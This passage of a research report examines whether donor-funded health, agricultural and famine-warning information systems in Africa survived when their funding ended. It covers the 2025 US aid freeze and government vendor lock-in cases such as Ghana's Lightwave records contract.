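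David McCann, who worked on technology for UNICEF in Uganda, defended the moratorium a month later in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (2012). He complained that a project tracking drug stocks in one district probably could not share data with a similar project in another. The education ministry had hired a private American company to write a program for tracking attendance. The company never finished it, and the documentation had only one sentence on how other software could connect to it. Meanwhile, an IT specialist at the Ministry of Health was moving dozens of old databases into DHIS2, open-source software that many countries use to run their national health statistics.

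Donors had reasons to keep starting their own projects. Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017), in *Beyond pilotitis*, observe that major health innovations usually come from negotiations in which each party pushes its preferred version. McCann urged large donors to stop budgeting for their own branded software. One reader replied that donors would always want some control over the information they paid for, and that the ministry should set common data standards and leave the choice of software open.

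The halt led the Ministry of Health to write a national policy and a strategy in 2013. Four years later, the ministry's *Uganda National eHealth Strategy 2017* still described a "fragmented landscape of ICT pilot projects" and a risk of more duplication. Taking over what donors had built took even longer. The ministry did not formally receive 16 national systems that Makerere University and the US government had developed over 15 years until March 2026, according to *Uganda Replaces Paper Records with Digital Health Systems* (Atwiine, 2026).

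### DHIS2 and its local teams

DHIS2 grew out of HISP, a network started in 1994 by researchers from Norway and the universities of the Western Cape and Cape Town. HISP expanded to Mozambique in 1999 and Tanzania in 2002. Its members wanted to build local skill in handling health data as well as software. Kimaro and Nhampossa, who belonged to the network, follow earlier work by fellow members Braa and colleagues in arguing that a system lasts when it becomes part of an organisation's routine and no longer depends on a special group such as donors.

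*Beyond Training* (Ikoona, Namulemo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 African countries had a national DHIS2 platform by 2020. These countries depend on a foreign supplier, the University of Oslo, which develops the core software. But because the code is free and open, a ministry can adapt it or hire someone else to do so. Tanzania's ministry had a supplier in its own country and could do neither. In these cases, having the right to change the code and people able to do it mattered more than the supplier's nationality.

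Local teams can adapt such software to new needs, as they did in Sierra Leone. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the country built an electronic disease-reporting system on DHIS2, with help from the US CDC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and others. In 2019 it became the first country in the WHO's African region where health facilities nationwide reported diseases electronically. When COVID-19 arrived, national teams adapted the system for contact tracing and laboratory results instead of commissioning a new one. They later used its data to coordinate the response to mpox and to a wave of synthetic drug use. The share of weekly reports that arrived complete rose from 68 per cent in 2015 to over 98 per cent in 2023, according to the country's own routine data.

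Open code was only part of the reason. Ikoona and colleagues also credit trained staff, common data definitions, a public health agency with a legal mandate, and text-message reporting where internet connections were poor. They contrast Kenya, which worked on skills, institutions, rules and equipment together during its rollout in 2011 and 2012, with Ethiopia, which had skills and equipment but was slower to coordinate its separate systems. The comparison is only suggestive, because they chose the countries to illustrate their theory and two of the five authors work for the Sierra Leonean agency whose record they praise.

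A national standard can also do damage when a ministry imposes it too early. Another reader of McCann's article described a remote district in a neighbouring country that had used a regional system very effectively. The district lost control of its system when the central ministry forced it to switch to an unfinished version of DHIS2 that local staff neither trusted nor knew how to use well.

The spread of DHIS2 also doesn't prove that countries can run it without aid. Ikoona and colleagues warn that platforms across Africa fall into disrepair when grants end and that trained staff leave for better-funded organisations. Malawi's patient-record system had run for 12 years when Moucheraud's team visited, but donors were still paying for it. Such systems had outlived individual projects and emergencies, but many first faced a sudden loss of aid when US funding stopped in 2025.

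### How good are the evaluations?

Evaluators rarely return to a project after its funding ends. In *Evaluating the sustainability of health programmes*, Ishola and Cekan (2019) report that fewer than 1 per cent of development projects were evaluated two or more years after they ended. The figure comes from earlier work by Cekan, whose consulting firm promotes such evaluations. Elsewhere in the article, it refers to any evaluation after funding ends, which is a looser test. Even if the true share were several times higher, most projects would still have no such evaluation, and the figure does not show how many projects survived.

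*Sustainability of Donor-Funded Health-Related Programs Beyond the Funding Lifecycle in Africa* (Ilesanmi and Afolabi, 2022) seems more encouraging. Ilesanmi and Afolabi retrieved 4,876 articles and could use nine. They classed seven of the nine (78 per cent) as reporting projects that lasted beyond their funding. The drop from 4,876 to nine partly reflects the search terms, since a broad search always returns many irrelevant articles. More importantly, the nine articles can support few conclusions.

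Only one of the studies that Ilesanmi and Afolabi reviewed, covering Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe, was about information systems. They counted it as a case of survival after funding, although the donors were still paying when the interviews took place. Their classification of other projects is also doubtful. According to the dates in their summary, researchers assessed two of the seven "sustained" projects in the year the project ended. Only three of the nine assessments clearly took place in a later year. Two of those found that the benefits had lasted and one found that they had not, which is far too few to give a success rate.

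In 2012, researchers revisited a water project in eastern Uganda that had closed more than a decade earlier. In one district, the number of boreholes had risen from 21 at the end of the project to 320 in 2011. Local people had learned to repair the equipment. A ministry cannot train its staff to repair software in the same way if it has no access to the code.

Ishola and Cekan limited their search to Nigeria and found 681 citations and four usable studies, none of them about information systems. The results were mixed. A programme for treating malaria at home lost its volunteers after the local government and the community failed to pay what they had pledged, while an HIV training scheme continued with federal money. None of the four studies compared the results with the project's original targets, so success could be judged by whichever measure looked best.

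Research on donor-funded systems makes survival look more common than it is, because researchers tend to choose large, successful systems and often visit while the grant is still running. A project that has ended has no office to visit and few staff to interview. An organisation that hopes for another grant also has little reason to pay for an evaluation that might show its last project did not survive.

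Other habits make failure look more common. Researchers building a replacement are likely to study a system in trouble. A ministry may also absorb a project so fully that it loses its name and evaluators don't look for it. Each old database that Uganda's ministry moved into DHIS2, for example, would count as lapsed, even though the ministry had retired it successfully and kept its data in use.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 systems still work five years after their funding ends, a survival rate of 40 per cent. If evaluators are three times as likely to study a working system as a dead one, about 67 per cent of the systems they study will be survivors:

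(400 × 3) ÷ (400 × 3 + 600) = 0.67

If they are three times as likely to study a dead one, the share falls to about 18 per cent:

400 ÷ (400 + 600 × 3) = 0.18

Nobody knows how strong either bias is, so the published rates are not a reliable measure of how often donor-funded systems last. The case studies are better evidence of how a ministry loses control, because a researcher can find out who held the source code in Tanzania without knowing how many other systems failed.

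## What became of donor-funded agricultural information systems?

Donors also paid for farming information systems, many of which had to find customers when the grant ended. A health ministry may keep a poor records system because it needs the statistics, but farmers can ignore a price service they find useless. Agriculture is therefore a good place to look for services that stopped for ordinary commercial reasons.

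A *market information system* collects, processes and distributes crop prices. Data collectors typically visit a sample of markets, record the prices of crops such as maize and groundnuts, and send the figures to a central office, where staff check them for errors and publish them by radio, text message or website. Farmers and traders use the prices to decide where and when to sell. Ministries use them to set policy and to judge when an area needs emergency aid, and some systems supply data to famine warning services such as the American network FEWS NET.

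### From one model to many

*Agricultural market information systems in developing countries* (Galtier, David-Benz and colleagues, 2014) describes two generations of these systems. The first appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, when the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed developing countries to free their farm markets. Supporters of the policy thought published prices would make markets more efficient, and sceptics hoped to catch traders who manipulated them.

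Agricultural information systems had the same design in almost every country. A public office or a project covered one country and one group of products, collected little except prices, and broadcast the same averages to everyone free of charge. Aid paid for most of this, and the project funding was certain to end. By the late 1990s, evaluators reported that the information was often late or unreliable. Operators who relied on national radio could not tell who was listening or what listeners needed.

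The second generation followed in the 2000s, as mobile phones spread. Farmers could request the price of a given crop in a given market, and operators could learn from these requests what people wanted. Farmers' organisations, charities, commodity exchanges and private companies ran systems alongside governments, and some of the companies planned to fund themselves through sales.

Researchers at two French institutes emailed 85 of these systems to find out how they worked and received 31 valid replies (36 per cent). All but two of the replies came from sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Ocean, although the researchers had also written to 28 systems in Asia and the Americas. Like much of the research on health systems, the survey missed systems that had already closed. Even the surviving systems that hoped to live on user fees were far from doing so. Private operators recovered only a small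 fraction of their costs from users and got most of their money from donors.

### Who pays for a price?

Kizito (2011), in *The Structure, Conduct, and Performance of Agricultural Market Information Systems*, used an email survey, case studies and earlier literature to examine the funding of 21 systems. Many had more than one source of money.

| Source of money | Government systems (11) | Other systems (10) |
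|---|---|---|
| Donors | 7 | 9 |
| Government budget | 11 | 1 |
| Subscriptions, sales and text-message fees | 4 | 7 |
| Sponsorship by companies | 0 | 4 |

No system in sub-Saharan Africa had become fully independent of donors. Kizito counted the systems that received each kind of funding but could not establish how much donors gave, and he warns that the sample is not representative. He also worked with the French institutes that ran the other survey, so the two studies are not fully independent.

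Accounts differ on how much Esoko, a private service that texts prices to farmers in Ghana and elsewhere, depended on donors. Mark Davies told a United Nations meeting in 2011 that donors supplied 25 per cent of its funds, which would make it less dependent than most such systems. But Galtier and colleagues report that charities were Esoko's main funders in Ghana and covered some farmers' costs. A company may record such payments as sales, although they would stop if the charity lost its own grant.

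Farmers' reluctance to pay does not mean that the information is worthless. Kizito estimates that Mozambican households with market information got about 12 per cent more for their maize, or $3.13 a year for an average seller. Across some 245,000 households the gain came to about $767,000, almost six times the $130,000 that it cost to run market information in 2002. The running cost per household was therefore small:

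$130,000 ÷ 245,000 = $0.53

Even 53 cents is hard to collect, because a farmer who has bought a price can share it with the whole village. The estimate also makes the public system look somewhat better than it was, since households got information from other sources too. Results elsewhere vary. Galtier and colleagues cite research in which farmers in an Esoko programme got about 10 per cent more for their maize, while a text-message service in India made no significant difference. Most of the Indian farmers sold at auction and may already have been getting a fair price.

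When users cannot support a system, the people who do support it become its real customers. Kizito describes donors as the main clients of the non-government systems and suggests that they may have adopted phones and websites more to please donors than to meet demand from farmers.

### The G-Soko grain exchange

G-Soko was meant to let people trade grain online as well as look up its price. The Eastern Africa Grain Council, a membership body for the grain trade, launched it in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania in August 2015. Farmers would store grain in certified warehouses and get receipts, which banks could accept as security for loans. Buyers across the region could then bid for the stored grain online. DAI's *Online Platform Launched to Connect East African Farmers to Markets* (2015) predicted that it would eventually link more than 250,000 farmers to the formal market.

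The money came from FoodTrade East and Southern Africa, a £35 million British aid programme that DAI managed from 2013 to 2018. According to The Standard's *Eastern Africa Grain Council signs a 400 million shillings Food trade deal* (2015), the programme gave the council 200 million shillings in 2014 and agreed to another 400 million in October 2015, partly to extend G-Soko across the region. At the time, G-Soko had been open for less than three months.

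Itad's *FoodTrade East and Southern Africa Final Evaluation* (2019) found that sales through the G-Soko platform reached less than 5 per cent of the target, though many of the programme's targets may have been unrealistic. The software crashed, and staff at some warehouses struggled to use it. Auctions took place only once a week, and a purchase took about a week to complete, compared with a day or two on the open market. Many buyers found better prices elsewhere and resented the commission. Some found a seller on the platform and then dealt with the seller directly. The platform's most successful part was a payment account that protected people trading with strangers.

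Most of these are ordinary reasons for a product to fail, but poor oversight also contributed to low demand. Buyers and sellers complained that they could not see all the completed trades and prices, which made it hard to check that the market was fair. Several people told Itad that the council held too much power without a credible regulator above it. Some warehouse operators were also traders, and some operators switched or mixed farmers' stocks. Farmers had no tested procedure for settling disputes, and banks hesitated to lend against grain that might not be there.

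Leavy, Rust-Smith and colleagues (2018) partly blame the timetable in *Case Evaluation Synthesis Report*. Many projects in the programme started slowly, and the need to show results within five years pushed them to expand before early users had seen any benefit. G-Soko's failure also damaged other projects, because the programme's managers had expected several of them to sell through it.

Gray and Gray (2018) gave a more favourable assessment in *Mid-Term Review of Sida's regional core support*, written for Sweden's aid agency, which also funded the grain council. They spent ten days in the three countries and reported that people who had used G-Soko found it useful, though this does not explain why so many others did not use it. They expected the platform to do better than almost any other commodity exchange in sub-Saharan Africa if the council could settle the complaints about commission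 and ease of use.

A local technology company, Virtual City, built the platform, according to The Standard's *Grain council moots online platform to link farmers to market*, so the vendor's nationality does not explain the failure either.

The council also ran a regional price service called RATIN. Gray and Gray found that such systems were becoming less useful, because traders could phone brokers in other towns and farmers could ask relatives. Smallholders appeared unwilling to pay for RATIN's text messages, which the reviewers thought the council could drop without much loss. They wanted to keep its website, because no trader alone could gather prices from so many countries. They concluded that it would still need money from donors or governments.

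### Advice by phone

Other services tell farmers when to plant, how much fertiliser to use or whether rain is coming. *Tapping the full potential of the digital revolution for agricultural extension* (Steinke, van Etten and colleagues, 2020) reports that many of these services closed after their first funding ended. It draws on earlier work from 2012 and gives no count, so the share that closed is unknown. According to the paper, the services had failed to win the support of policy-makers or find a workable business model, and their advice often arrived at the wrong time or did not match what farmers needed.

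Funding rules contributed to this mismatch. Donors often wanted a complete design before they would pay for a service, so developers chose the technology before spending much time with farmers. When developers later learned what farmers needed, they had little freedom to change the plan. Heeks described this design-reality gap in government projects generally.

*Error 404, farmer not found*, a 2024 working paper from CGIAR's Initiative on Digital Innovation, looks at why farmers ignore such services even when the content is good. It lists 18 habits that get in the way, based on the experience of researchers at CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, in 12 projects across Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Farmers in Thailand did not answer automated calls because they distrusted unknown numbers. In Rwanda, many read only the first screen of a text message, which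 on a basic phone shows less than half the message. Vietnamese farmers could not follow advice that named a pesticide's active ingredient but not its brand.

The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and they did not measure how common each habit is. They also cite an outside estimate that about 10 per cent of the roughly 500 million smallholders in poorer countries, or some 50 million people, actively use at least one digital farming service. These figures show low use, not closure, although the cost of a service with few users is hard to justify.

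The habit of changing phone numbers also makes faults harder to correct. Phone companies in many countries offer bonuses for new SIM cards, so some farmers change their number often. If a ministry found it had sent the wrong pesticide dose, it could correct the message on its own system but might not be able to reach everyone who had received the old one.

### Which closures are failures of oversight?

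A service can close for several reasons at once, but it helps to ask what would have kept it going.

| Cause of closure | What might have kept the service going | Does it bear on oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | A better or cheaper service | Usually not |
| No budget line | Public money after the grant | Partly, because the donor's timetable decides when the service ends |
| No local maintainer | Trained staff or a second supplier | Yes |
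| No right to the software or data | A licence and a full copy of the records | Yes |

A lack of demand is normally a business failure. If the grain council dropped RATIN's text messages because nobody would pay for them, that would count as retiring the service. The exception is when people avoid a service because they cannot check it, as some did with G-Soko.

An information system without its own budget line can weaken long before it closes. Public price collectors in Mozambique's Nampula province once covered markets in 15 districts, but Kizito found that they had money for only four. In Zambia, untrained people collected prices in some districts. Trained staff left both systems because of low pay, so fewer people remained to notice a wrong figure.

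Farm weather services in Ghana ran into trouble when an American company they relied on for data went out of business. *Country-specific challenges to improving effectiveness, scalability and sustainability of agricultural climate services* (2022), a study of six African countries, notes that donors had paid the company to serve farmers in several of them. A domestic supplier could also have gone bankrupt, so the closure was a risk of relying on a vendor, whether foreign or not. But the study argues that paying foreign forecasters also diverted support from national weather services, which typically hold far more data from local weather stations. The study relies heavily on its authors' own experience of working with these institutions, which may make them more sympathetic to public providers.

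Even a foreign supplier that is still in business can harm a public body. In Senegal, a donor paid a European company to issue weather forecasts, which conflicted with those of the national weather service. Some of the company's forecasts were inaccurate, and farmers who did not know where they came from lost trust in the national service.

There is much less evidence on rights to software and data. Steinke and colleagues blame the closures on poor design, weak political support and a lack of revenue, not on missing licences. That may be because a service that runs out of money usually closes before a ministry tries to take over the code. Data rights also caused problems in services that were still running. Galtier and colleagues found that the telephone company usually kept the records of farmers' requests. The service's operator therefore could not use them to see which information farmers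 used, and a ministry that took over the service would have had to start without them.

### A place in the state budget

By 2014, most public market information systems had secured state budget funding, according to Galtier and colleagues. The money was often too little for the systems to work well and left nothing for improvements. Some of it still came from donors, who contribute to government budgets. Even so, rich countries normally fund such systems through taxes. The US Department of Agriculture had published fruit and vegetable prices for more than 95 years when Kizito wrote.

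A government can also require traders to pay. Ethiopian law obliges most coffee traders to use the national commodity exchange, and part of their fee pays for sending prices to coffee farmers. This method suits an export crop that passes through few hands, but it would be much harder to apply to maize or beans, which are traded through many informal channels.

Mali's cereal price service is one of two systems there that lasted. It began inside the state grain board and later moved to the national association of farmers' chambers, which gave it office space. The service receives tax money, sells market research to donors and companies, and lets local offices choose some of what they collect and publish. Kizito found that this kind of control over money and management mattered more to a system's performance than whether the government ran it.

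Mali had Africa's first national programme of weather advice for farmers, which Switzerland funded from 1982 to 2005. The programme set up a working group from several ministries, which was still meeting in 2022 and issuing a bulletin every ten days in the rainy season. Since 2012 the government has required the national weather agency to raise money of its own, but the agency has too few staff and too little equipment to sell enough services to cover its costs.

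## What happened when US funding stopped in 2025?

In January 2025, many donor-funded information systems lost US support within days. President Trump froze US foreign aid on 20 January for a 90-day review, and on 24 January the government ordered organisations working on its aid programmes to stop. The order covered PEPFAR, the HIV programme that supported many African record systems, and most of what the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded. Nobody had time to arrange a handover, so the freeze was an unplanned test of which systems could continue without US support.

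### PEPFAR's data systems go dark

On Monday 27 January, officials around the world learned by email that PEPFAR's data systems would close at 6 p.m. Washington time, roughly three hours later. They were advised to copy key documents and data first, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Erasing 76 Crimes (2025). In Nairobi the email arrived at about eleven at night. NPR (2025) also reported that all of the programme's data systems went offline that Monday. They included DATIM, the global database PEPFAR used to collect results from the countries it supported.

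The closure removed the main means of measuring the freeze's effects. Lankiewicz, Sharp and colleagues (2025), in *Early impacts of the PEPFAR stop‐work order*, surveyed 153 PEPFAR-funded organisations in 27 countries. Within a week of the freeze, 91 per cent of those that collected and monitored data had cut back or cancelled that work. A waiver in early February allowed some life-saving services to resume, but in a smaller follow-up survey some organisations reported being locked out of payroll or data systems. UNAIDS (2025), the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, found that data entry had stopped at PEPFAR's sites in Togo.

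PEPFAR's public data platform later returned without any programme results for the 2025 financial year. Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar (2026) report in *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* that the State Department released the first of these results on 17 April 2026, and only for July to September 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats quoted the official reason, which was that earlier quarters had "reporting and implementation challenges which limit data interpretability". They asked for the missing quarters' results and a plan to enable each country's own data system to take over the detailed reporting.

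The official reason is partly justified. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) uses all four quarters of PEPFAR's data, taken from a version that had appeared online by mistake in January 2026. The data do not distinguish a clinic that treated nobody from one that sent no report. The number of people recorded as receiving HIV treatment fell by 3.5 million, from 19.0 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 15.5 million in the first quarter of 2025. About 3.1 million of that fall came from clinics with gaps in their reporting, many of them in South Africa, where PEPFAR collects some results only once a year. At clinics that reported every quarter, the number fell by about 350,000, or 2 per cent.

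By July to September the recorded total was back to 20.1 million. The Center for Global Development's post *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* took the more pessimistic view of the 2025 figures. Some of the missing patients probably did go without drugs, since many clinics had closed or lost staff. But nobody can tell from these data whether patients went without drugs at the clinics with reporting gaps, which may be where patients fared worst.

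### What Kenya lost

The US funded most of Kenya's national health record systems. They included the Kenya Health Information System (KHIS), which holds the national health statistics and runs on DHIS2, and separate systems for patient records, vaccination, blood and medical supplies. On 10 March 2025 the health ministry sent President Ruto and his cabinet a briefing on the cuts. *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of ‘domino effect’ of US health cuts* (Jerving, 2025) reports that the briefing warned that data systems were vulnerable. The ministry named seven platforms in trouble, including KHIS, and complained of "maintenance gaps and technology shortages", according to *Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (Muchangi, 2025). That month health officials also said they had lost "backend" access, which meant they could no longer reach the underlying data to analyse it in new ways.

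On 27 March, a Kenyan newspaper ran the headline *Patients on their own as US takes custody of critical heathcare data*. The country's data commissioner opened an investigation the next day, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Data Protection Office Begins Probe* (2025). On 1 April, UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) stated that KHIS "has been down due to the US funding cuts", which had held up HIV reporting. A UNAIDS update under the same title on 4 April cited only "media reports" that KHIS figures were inaccessible. The ministry announced the same day that patient data was safe on its own servers and unaffected by the suspension of aid.

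Some of these accounts may not conflict, since a ministry can hold patient records safely while its analysts cannot query them. The ministry's assurance is still hard to reconcile with its own briefing of 10 March, and it had an obvious reason to calm patients who feared that their HIV status was in foreign hands. UNAIDS later fell back on "media reports", which makes its earlier statement less convincing. The officials' complaint about backend access seems the most reliable account, because it is specific and came from people who used the systems. Muchangi reported on 2 June that officials, especially those working on HIV, still lacked full access, so for some of them the loss lasted at least two months.

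There is much less evidence that the United States took possession of the data. According to Kenyans.co.ke's summary, the newspaper story's main factual claim was that the US had withdrawn up to 140 million shillings for maintaining the systems.

Reports also disagree about where the servers were and who ran them. The ministry said it hosted them itself. Muchangi wrote that the government managed most of the platforms but USAID-funded organisations operated the servers. TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* said the systems were hosted in the United States, and a later commentary, HapaKenya's *Why we should fight for Kenya's data sovereignty* (2026), named Amazon and Microsoft as the hosts. Hosting in the United States would have been legally awkward, because Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 requires health data to be stored in Kenya (Munga and Mosero, *Kenya's Health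 Deal Is a Stress Test*, 2026).

Muchangi's account would explain the loss of access even if no server was abroad. The ministry can't access a server in Nairobi if the only people who can administer it work for a contractor that the US government has ordered to stop work.

### Bringing the data home

In May 2025 the Kenyan health minister, Aden Duale, told the World Health Assembly in Geneva that African countries needed secure, locally managed data systems. By December his ministry was describing the move as done. Ouma Oluga, the principal secretary for medical services, said that hospitals now fed their data into a government-managed pipeline and that the government stored all the registries, according to The Standard's *Oluga* (2025). The sign-in page of the ministry's *KHIS Aggregate* is on the government's Digital Health Agency domain, which fits his account but does not show where the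 servers are.

Local control has not prevented breakdowns. Citizen Digital's *SHA systems affected by widespread service interruption, downtime* describes an outage across Kenya's state-run digital health services. The technicians who had to restore them, however, answered to a Kenyan agency.

Oluga was defending a five-year health agreement that Kenya and the United States had signed on 4 December 2025, under which Kenya would supply aggregated data from its national platforms. The American strategy behind the deal ties later payments to performance targets, so the United States needs the data to decide how much to pay. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, note that Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data, but they find no clear way for Kenya to check how the United States uses the data or to make sure they are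 deleted on time. Two of the three work for a Kenyan legal rights group that had already pressed the data commissioner over the 2025 disruption, so they approached the deal as critics.

Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing terms, and then the whole agreement, until it could hear a case against them. But it could not have ordered the US government to keep the earlier systems running, because that government is foreign. Legal challenges limited how far the CDC, a US agency, carried out the freeze, but a Kenyan clinic had to wait for others to bring and win those cases.

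### Were the national systems still online?

The University of Oslo team that develops DHIS2 asked its network of local support groups what had happened in each country, and published the results in April 2025 in *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems*. Many systems tied to a single project or disease programme had shut down, but all the national DHIS2 systems were still online and local staff were still collecting data. In some countries, though, the core technical team, paid entirely by US agencies, was on furlough. In others, data collection had stopped for programmes such as tuberculosis.

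The developer has an interest in this finding because it depends largely on grants from global health funders and used the survey to argue for more investment in systems like its own. It called the survey informal and did not say how many countries had replied or what counted as online. It also mentioned that Kenya's ministry had lost access to its patient-record system in March, and UNAIDS had just reported that KHIS, a national DHIS2 system, was down. The broad claim is still probably right, because others would easily notice if a national website went offline, but the claim is little help in judging whether the figures on those websites were complete.

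A survey by the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of organisations that support health data, was less reassuring. In February 2025 it received 79 responses from 37 countries. Only 33.3 per cent of the systems covered were fully operational, and 69.7 per cent had suffered disruption to data management and reporting. Non-governmental bodies made up 90 per cent of the respondents. DHIS2's developer, which reported these figures, argued that they were a poor guide to national systems. The argument suits the developer, but it is fair, since charities and contractors probably know most about the systems they run themselves.

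The two surveys can both be right. For example, a national system's website may still work after the clerks who entered tuberculosis cases have lost their jobs. The developer could count that system as online, but a charity that relied on the tuberculosis figures would be unlikely to call it fully operational.

*Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) reports survey replies from 76 HIV clinics and programmes in 32 countries in mid-2025. Twenty-one per cent reported disruption to managing patient records, and 33 per cent reported staff shortages or layoffs. Most of these clinics were in cities and all belonged to a research network, so small rural clinics may have done worse.

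A country could also lose access to data that nobody had deleted. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which USAID helped fund, are the best source of health data for many of the 90 or more countries they cover. According to *When health data go dark*, the programme's staff in the United States could not approve new users or new requests after late January 2025. Volunteers saved the published estimates and maps, but these could not replace the full datasets.

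### Famine warnings with countries missing

FEWS NET, the American famine warning network, combines crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger months ahead. USAID funded it and a private contractor ran it. The US funding freeze took its website and data offline in January 2025. FEWS NET relaunched the site in June after what it called a "brief pause" (FEWS NET, 2025). Its regular country reports were due to return in stages from July, and its teams still had to fill the gaps in data collection.

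The pause affected more than the network's own readers. Simons (2025), in *Our interconnected humanitarian data and analysis ecosystem*, explains that analysts recognise a coming famine partly by comparing current conditions with those before earlier famines, so they need old data as well as new. Other warning systems were also linked to FEWS NET. For example, many national and regional platforms for monitoring crops and drought rely on a rainfall dataset that a Californian university built to support FEWS NET.

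A year later the network was running, but some countries were missing. In early August 2026 Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who heads the charity Refugees International, looked up Somalia on a flight there and found only a grey outline on the map. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reported that the network's outlook for food aid needs on 14 August left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. About 6.5 million Somalis were short of food at the time. FEWS NET had published nothing on the hunger crisis in Gaza since autumn 2025.

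The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities". After former officials and charities protested, it promised on 31 August that reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen would resume in September. Konyndyk suspected that the administration did not want its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts. The United States had cut aid to all three countries, which fits his suspicion but does not prove it. Under the promise, the State Department would still choose which countries to cover.

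PEPFAR's reporting also narrowed. Kates and colleagues found that it no longer covered HIV prevention among groups such as prisoners and men who have sex with men, and that several other measures had become optional. One of these, the number of girls and young women completing a prevention programme, fell by 86 per cent in a year. The administration had cut that programme sharply, but the fall may exaggerate the decline in services because clinics no longer had to report the number. A ministry that relied on PEPFAR's figures would not have known how far services had declined, even with a working database.

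A serious argument for keeping famine data under foreign control is that national governments may interfere with it. Governments often resist the word "famine" because it can frighten off investors, and Simons notes that some have suppressed findings of famine. National governments take part in the main international system for classifying food crises, whereas USAID led FEWS NET. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy, told NPR that a system loses credibility if governments can influence it, even by deciding where analysts may collect data.

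This is a good reason to keep the data away from the government whose country is going hungry, but a weaker reason to give one other government sole control, because that government may also have interests there, as the United States did in Somalia. Several warning systems with different funders would give better protection. Some already exist at the United Nations, but they share data with one another, and the international classification system was also short of money in 2025.

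### What the survivors had in common

The systems that kept running tended to have a local host, local staff, software the country was free to use and change, and money from its own budget. These advantages usually came together, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

| System | Who ran it | Who paid | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATIM | US government | US government | Shut down within days |
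| FEWS NET | US contractor | US government | Offline until June 2025 |
| Kenya's KHIS | Ministry, perhaps on contractors' servers | Mainly the US | Some access lost; accounts differ |
| Other national DHIS2 systems | Ministries and local teams | Governments and donors, in varying shares | Online, but some teams on furlough |
| Sri Lanka's maternal and child health system | Ministry | Sri Lankan government | Kept running |

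DATIM was built on DHIS2, the same open-source software that Sri Lanka uses. Anyone could copy the code, but only the US government could keep the DATIM database open, so software rights did not determine who got through the first weeks. The open code would have helped a country build a replacement if it had its own copy of the data and people who knew the software.

Control of the servers mattered most at first. Some national systems stayed online even though the United States had paid for their entire technical team, which suggests that a system can keep running for a while after funding for its staff ends, if nobody abroad can switch it off. Staff matter as soon as something breaks or needs changing. Kenya was badly exposed to losing staff because the United States supported about 41,500 of its health workers, 18 per cent of the total, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *The System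 is Folding in on Itself* (2025).

The effect of a domestic budget line is harder to judge, because DHIS2's developer published its survey only ten weeks after the freeze. A ministry can put off security updates and new features for that long without its website failing. Sri Lanka's officials credited full government funding for their system's stability, but they also had local skills and ran the system themselves. Domestic funding can also be cut. Physicians for Human Rights reports that Kenya's government reduced its own allocation to the health ministry during the same period.

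HIV treatment raises the same difficulty. The number of patients on treatment remained largely stable at clinics that kept reporting, and Honermann suggested to The Spokesman-Review that this was because health ministries own and mainly operate more than three-quarters of PEPFAR's treatment sites. But treatment was also one of the few services the February waiver allowed to continue. Neither DHIS2's survey nor the one by Brazier and colleagues breaks down its results by who hosted a system, employed its staff and paid for it, so they cannot show how much each of these contributed.

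## What do vendor lock-in cases in government show?

A government can lose control of a system it pays for. Ghana's health ministry and Britain's Post Office both relied for years on software that only the supplier could fully open or repair, and both struggled to stop using it. Neither system was an AI model, but both histories are long enough to show what happened when the relationship with the supplier broke down.

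### Ghana's hospital records

In March 2019 Ghana's health ministry hired Lightwave eHealthcare Solutions to computerise patient records at 950 public and church-run health facilities within three years, for $100 million. A smaller project had already put the company's software, the Lightwave Health Information Management System (LHIMS), into facilities in one region. The ministry chose Lightwave without competitive bidding. According to The Custodian's *Okoe-Boye rejects Akandoh's Lightwave eHealth claims* (2025), the procurement authority had approved $186.79 million before a value-for-money audit reduced the price.

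In June 2021 the ministry made LHIMS the only authorised records system for these hospitals. The Ghanaian think tank IMANI objected in African Liberty's *Is Ghana's Health Minister about to Destroy the country's Digitization Progress?*, complaining that hospitals were having to drop products from local firms that had won their customers in competition. IMANI was taking those firms' side, but it also warned that one vendor would become a single point of failure, and that warning proved sound.

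The ministry extended the contract twice before it expired on 31 December 2024. In October 2025 the health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, accused Lightwave of taking about $77 million for less than half the work, since it had connected only 450 facilities. The Information Services Department's *GHIMS gives state ownership of Ghanaian medical records* reports that he also cited a forensic audit that found computer equipment worth at least $18 million was missing or below standard.

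Lightwave replied that a count of facilities was misleading because a teaching hospital was worth far more under the contract than a village health centre. Class FM's *Lightwave E-Healthcare refutes Health Minister's claims over National E-Health System* reproduces the company's statement.

| Type of facility | Number | Share of the price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospitals | 4 | 21 |
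| Regional hospitals | 6 | 22 |
| District and other hospitals | 243 | 29 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 2 | 1 |
| Polyclinics | 49 | 6 |
| Health centres | 646 | 17 |
| Miscellaneous | – | 4 |

Lightwave says it had finished all the hospitals in the top three rows, worth $72 million, and about 197 other sites. That answers the minister's percentages, but the contract tied payment to milestones. By Lightwave's account, the milestones for the first two years were worth $66.4 million, and the ministry accepts that it met them. Bernard Okoe-Boye, a former health minister who defends the deal, told The Custodian that Lightwave had received $76.99 million, and that $10.6 million of its advance was still unused in December 2024. The difference is almost exactly the value of those milestones:

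76.99 − 10.6 = $66.4 million

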